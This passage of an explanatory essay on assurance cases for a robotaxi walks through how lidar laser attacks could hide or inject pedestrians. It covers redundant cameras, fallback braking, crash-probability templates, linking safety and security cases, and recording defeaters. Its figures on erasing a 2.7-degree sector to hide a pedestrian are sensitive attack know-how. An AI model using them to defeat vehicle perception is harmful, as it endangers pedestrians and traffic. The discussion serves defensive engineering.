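Ordinary driving data reveal little about attacks, but they are good evidence of how a sensor performs when the attack doesn't reach it. The laser doesn't change what the cameras record, so engineers can take recorded drives, delete the lidar points on each pedestrian, and measure the distance at which the complete software first detects that pedestrian. If it detects the pedestrian in time in all of 3,000 independent approaches, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of late detections is 1 in 1,000. Fewer runs on a closed road, with a real laser and a dummy pedestrian, would show whether deleting points imitates the attack accurately.

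The bound has to hold separately for each condition, because the attacker chooses when to attack. Suppose the cameras detect 1 pedestrian in 1,000 late by day, but 1 in 20 late on unlit streets at night. The argument has to use the 1 in 20 figure, even if the average over all drives looks good. The company could limit the car to 30 km/h on unlit streets. With a separate camera detector and enough test drives, the evidence for subclaim 3 could be strong by day, but it would probably stay much weaker at night.

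Weaknesses that the sensors share are the main defeater. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise against assuming that different channels fail independently and recommend measuring how their failures are related. In the robotaxi, the channels could fail together in at least two ways:

- The software that combines the sensors may ignore a pedestrian whom the lidar doesn't confirm, much as the one camera-lidar detector in the *ATLAS* tests missed cars that were still visible in the image.
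- The laser may spill onto a camera mounted beside the lidar and dazzle it, unless the camera has an infrared filter.

*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example involving a small drone. The drone's safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. But when the individual sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action too late.

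Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a backup channel also gives attackers another means of attack. Braking for a pedestrian that only the cameras detect defends the robotaxi against removal, but it makes injection easier, because someone can then stop the vehicle with a picture of a pedestrian.

A defence against injected objects can also make it easier to hide real ones. *You Can't See Me* examined a defence that discards objects whose lidar points look fake. With this defence on, an attacker could hide a pedestrian by erasing a sector 2.7 degrees wide, compared with 3.3 degrees without it. The few real points that remained looked fake, so the defence discarded the pedestrian. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat its injection tests whenever it adds a defence against removal, and its removal tests whenever it adds a defence against injection.

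### Subclaim 4: the fallback is safe

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, note that a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be critical. A robotaxi that stops at the first sign of trouble creates a new danger if it stops on tram tracks or in a tunnel.

Needless emergency stops also endanger the traffic behind. Suppose the following driver is also doing 50 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes just as hard, the driver needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a collision. If it slows at 2 m/s², 4 metres is enough. The robotaxi should therefore slow gently when it suspects an attack and brake hard only when a sensor reports something in its path.

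The evidence would be a count of false alarms in ordinary driving, plus simulations and closed-road tests that include following cars. This evidence can be fairly strong because false alarms happen often enough to count. Its defeater is an attacker who sets off alarms on purpose. If the car slows gently, such an attacker can cause little more than a traffic jam, so the company might accept this as residual risk.

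To pull over, the car also needs an estimate of its position. Nagata and colleagues found that lidar spoofing can falsify this estimate, so if the car detects a possible attack, it should rely on inertial sensors until it has stopped.

### Subclaim 5: monitoring exposes false assumptions

The evidence for the assumption about the cameras is strong because the company can check it every day in ordinary traffic. Whenever the lidar detects a pedestrian, the car can record when the cameras alone detected the same person. If the cameras are late more often than 1 time in 1,000, the company learns this before an attacker does.

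The assumption that attackers reach only one lidar and leave the cameras alone is harder to test. The car can save a recording whenever the cameras detect a pedestrian whom the lidar misses. But if an attack hides the pedestrian from both, nothing triggers a recording, and the company might learn of the attack only after a crash.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term contextual doubt for doubt about external conditions that the developer can't control, and mentions monitoring in operation as one way to manage it. Monitoring can reduce this doubt, but any attack that causes no disagreement between the sensors remains a defeater.

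### Linking a detector's misses to crashes

The top claim concerns risk to people, but much of the evidence concerns a detector's misses, and many published cases do not fully connect the two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives examples of claims at both levels, such as a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. It does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

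Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template that fills this gap. For each dangerous scenario, they split the probability of a crash into three factors:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misses | scenario) × P(crash | scenario, misses)

"Misses" here means a sequence of missed detections long enough to be dangerous. In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and relies on the lidar detector PointPillars:

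1. In the worst case, an interruption in braking of 0.48 seconds causes a crash. At ten scans a second, that is five scans.
2. The tracking software remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. So it takes at least 14 misses to cause a crash.
3. On recorded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of scans. Allowing for the small samples, Salay and colleagues use upper bounds of 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones.
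4. An approach lasts at most 55 scans. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common crowded scenes are, it is about 1 in 10,000.
5. They assume pessimistically that there is a stopped car at every intersection, that intersections are 500 metres apart, and that 14 misses always cause a crash.

Together these figures allow one crash in about 5,000 kilometres, which would be unacceptable in a real service. But the template shows that crowded scenes, which make up about 4% of the total, contribute almost 90% of the risk, so they are where the detector most needs improvement.

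Salay and colleagues note that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If misses within an approach were perfectly correlated, the chance of a dangerous sequence in ordinary scenes would be 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 87,000.

A laser attack is an extreme case of this. One could add it to the template as another condition, next to "crowded", in which the detector misses everything. The tracker's memory wouldn't help if the attack began before the lidar had detected the obstacle. Each attack would then lead to a crash, and attacks on 1 approach in 10,000 would double the total risk. If the cameras are late in only 1 attack in 1,000, attacks would have to be 1,000 times as frequent to have the same effect.

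Salay and colleagues expect that changing the detector will usually not change how often a scenario occurs. This assumption in the template holds for rain but not for attacks, because an attacker will prefer a car with a worse detector. The probability of an attack is therefore linked to the probability that it succeeds, and a company can't estimate the probability of an attack from data collected when its cars were harder to fool.

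Templates of this kind are called argument patterns. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes them as reusable structures with placeholders that engineers fill in for their own system. The paper's own patterns are for cars that take spoken or written instructions and have to refuse dangerous ones. A pattern saves work and makes omissions easier to spot, but a gap in the pattern, such as a missing placeholder for attackers, carries over into every case that uses it.

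Loba and colleagues use one argument to show how the manufacturer reduces the risk and another to show why the first should be trusted. The claim that the cameras find the pedestrian by 23 metres belongs to the first argument, and the claim that the 3,000 test approaches were independent of each other belongs to the second. If an assurance case mixes the two, a reviewer can easily conclude that the car is safe just because it was tested many times.

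### Joining the safety case and the security case

A manufacturer usually has both a safety case and a security case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) explains that car makers had long written safety cases under ISO 26262 when ISO/SAE 21434 began requiring a security case as well. The paper presents CASCADE, an approach to building security cases that fit the newer standard.

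The laser attack needs both cases, one for the attacker and one for what happens to the pedestrian. Adler and Klaes describe how to connect separate cases, using a method they developed for components from different suppliers. Each case contains its guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. Another case then has to guarantee those assumptions, and any that no case guarantees become limits on how people may use the system.

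For the robotaxi, the safety case would guarantee that the car stops for a pedestrian, assuming that no listed attack disables the lidar and the cameras together. The security case would have to guarantee that assumption. If the security team later learns of a device that can disable both together, the security guarantee fails, and the safety team knows immediately which claim is affected.

Bloomfield and colleagues go further and recommend a single hazard analysis that includes security from the start. That seems better for a new vehicle, because the two teams would agree on the threats before the design is fixed. For a vehicle that already has two finished cases, linking them is more realistic. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that combined cases are still new and that many decisions in them depend on expert judgement.

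### How to record a defeater

Engineers commonly sort defeaters by what they attack. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives three types, and the robotaxi's camera claim has an example of each:

- A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false. The cameras may miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.
- An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. Deleting lidar points from old recordings doesn't show whether the laser also dazzles a camera.
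- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. Even if the cameras find the pedestrian, the car may not brake, because the planning software may wait for the lidar to confirm.

Later reviewers need to know how the manufacturer dealt with each defeater. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that companies mostly record defeaters inconsistently. Some published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard card for each one. A card for the robotaxi, with invented entries, might look like this:

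| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and status | 1 December 2026, open |
| Claim it challenges | The cameras find the pedestrian by 23 metres |
| Defeater | Unless the pedestrian wears dark clothes on an unlit street |
| Source | Replay of night drives with lidar points deleted |
| Why it matters | The attacker can choose the street and the hour |
| Reviewers | A camera engineer and an outside security analyst |
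| Response | Limit of 30 km/h on unlit streets |
| Limits of the response | The map of street lighting may be out of date |
| Residual risk | Pedestrians whom the cameras find only within 10 metres |
| Next review | After every change to the camera software, and by 1 June 2027 |

The number of resolved defeaters is a weak measure of confidence in an assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 11|12 means that the developers have resolved 11 of 12 defeaters. Resolving one more is supposed to raise confidence, but the notation doesn't define by how much. If the unresolved defeater is the pedestrian in dark clothes, 11|12 is a poor result. Developers can also improve the count by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

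### When a claim expires

A claim about attackers becomes less reliable with time, even if the car stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically, after any update to a safety-related component, and when new information about threats appears. Gohar and colleagues' cards record the events that should lead to a new review. For the robotaxi, these could be:

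- a published attack that reaches lidar and cameras together
- a finished laser device on sale
- a change to the lidar, the cameras or the software that combines them
- an unexplained disagreement between sensors in the fleet's recordings
- a move to a new city or a higher speed limit

Such a list only works if somebody notices the event, so the claim also needs an expiry date that applies by default. That date should depend on how quickly similar evidence has gone out of date. One lidar's pulse fingerprint resisted removal for only about a year, so a two-year claim that relied on it would have been false for about half that time. Six months would be more sensible for claims about a sensor's resistance, while the stopping-distance formula needs no expiry date.

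The lapse also needs a consequence, or a busy company will be inclined to extend the date without repeating the tests. For example, if nobody has renewed the claim by 1 June, the company could limit its robotaxis to 30 km/h until somebody does. The company can automate much of the renewal, since replaying recorded drives through new software takes computing time but few people.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

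Critics object that assurance cases can be written to justify a decision a company has already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses this as "paper safety". A related problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that the robotaxi is safe might test the cameras at night with pedestrians in light coats and not think to test them with pedestrians in dark coats.

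The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) cites the crash to show what can happen when people concentrate on proving a claim.

*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) builds the argument on analyses that engineers carried out to find hazards, before anyone had to show that the system was safe. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, part of the case and records the answers to them. Both approaches help, but the same people may still do the searching and overlook the same problems.

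Language models can provide a second opinion on an assurance case. *CoDefeater* tested GPT-3.5 on the claims from two assurance cases, one of them for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the defeaters that human analysts had found and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five new ones for a drone, including attacks by birds, which do happen. It had trouble with defeaters that question an unstated assumption. These matter most for attacks, because a case may never state assumptions such as "nobody will tamper with the signs". Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably miss fewer defeaters.

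In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company fills its case with harmless defeaters and leaves out the serious ones. The robotaxi's case could list forty minor doubts about calibration, omit any about dark clothes, and still look more thorough than a case that lists five serious doubts.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that there is little empirical evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Most practitioners consider them effective, according to the same paper, but practitioners are not neutral judges of their own method. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms, including that assurance cases capture uncertainty poorly and depend on a good regulatory culture.

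These criticisms are a reason to check whether an assurance case has ever led to a change in the vehicle. The case in the illustration led to a lower speed on unlit streets and gentler braking after an alarm. If a case has never led the company to change a speed limit, add a test or delay a launch, it is probably a formality. A regulator could also hire an outside team, give it a laser, a closed road and a month, and ask it to make the car hit a dummy.
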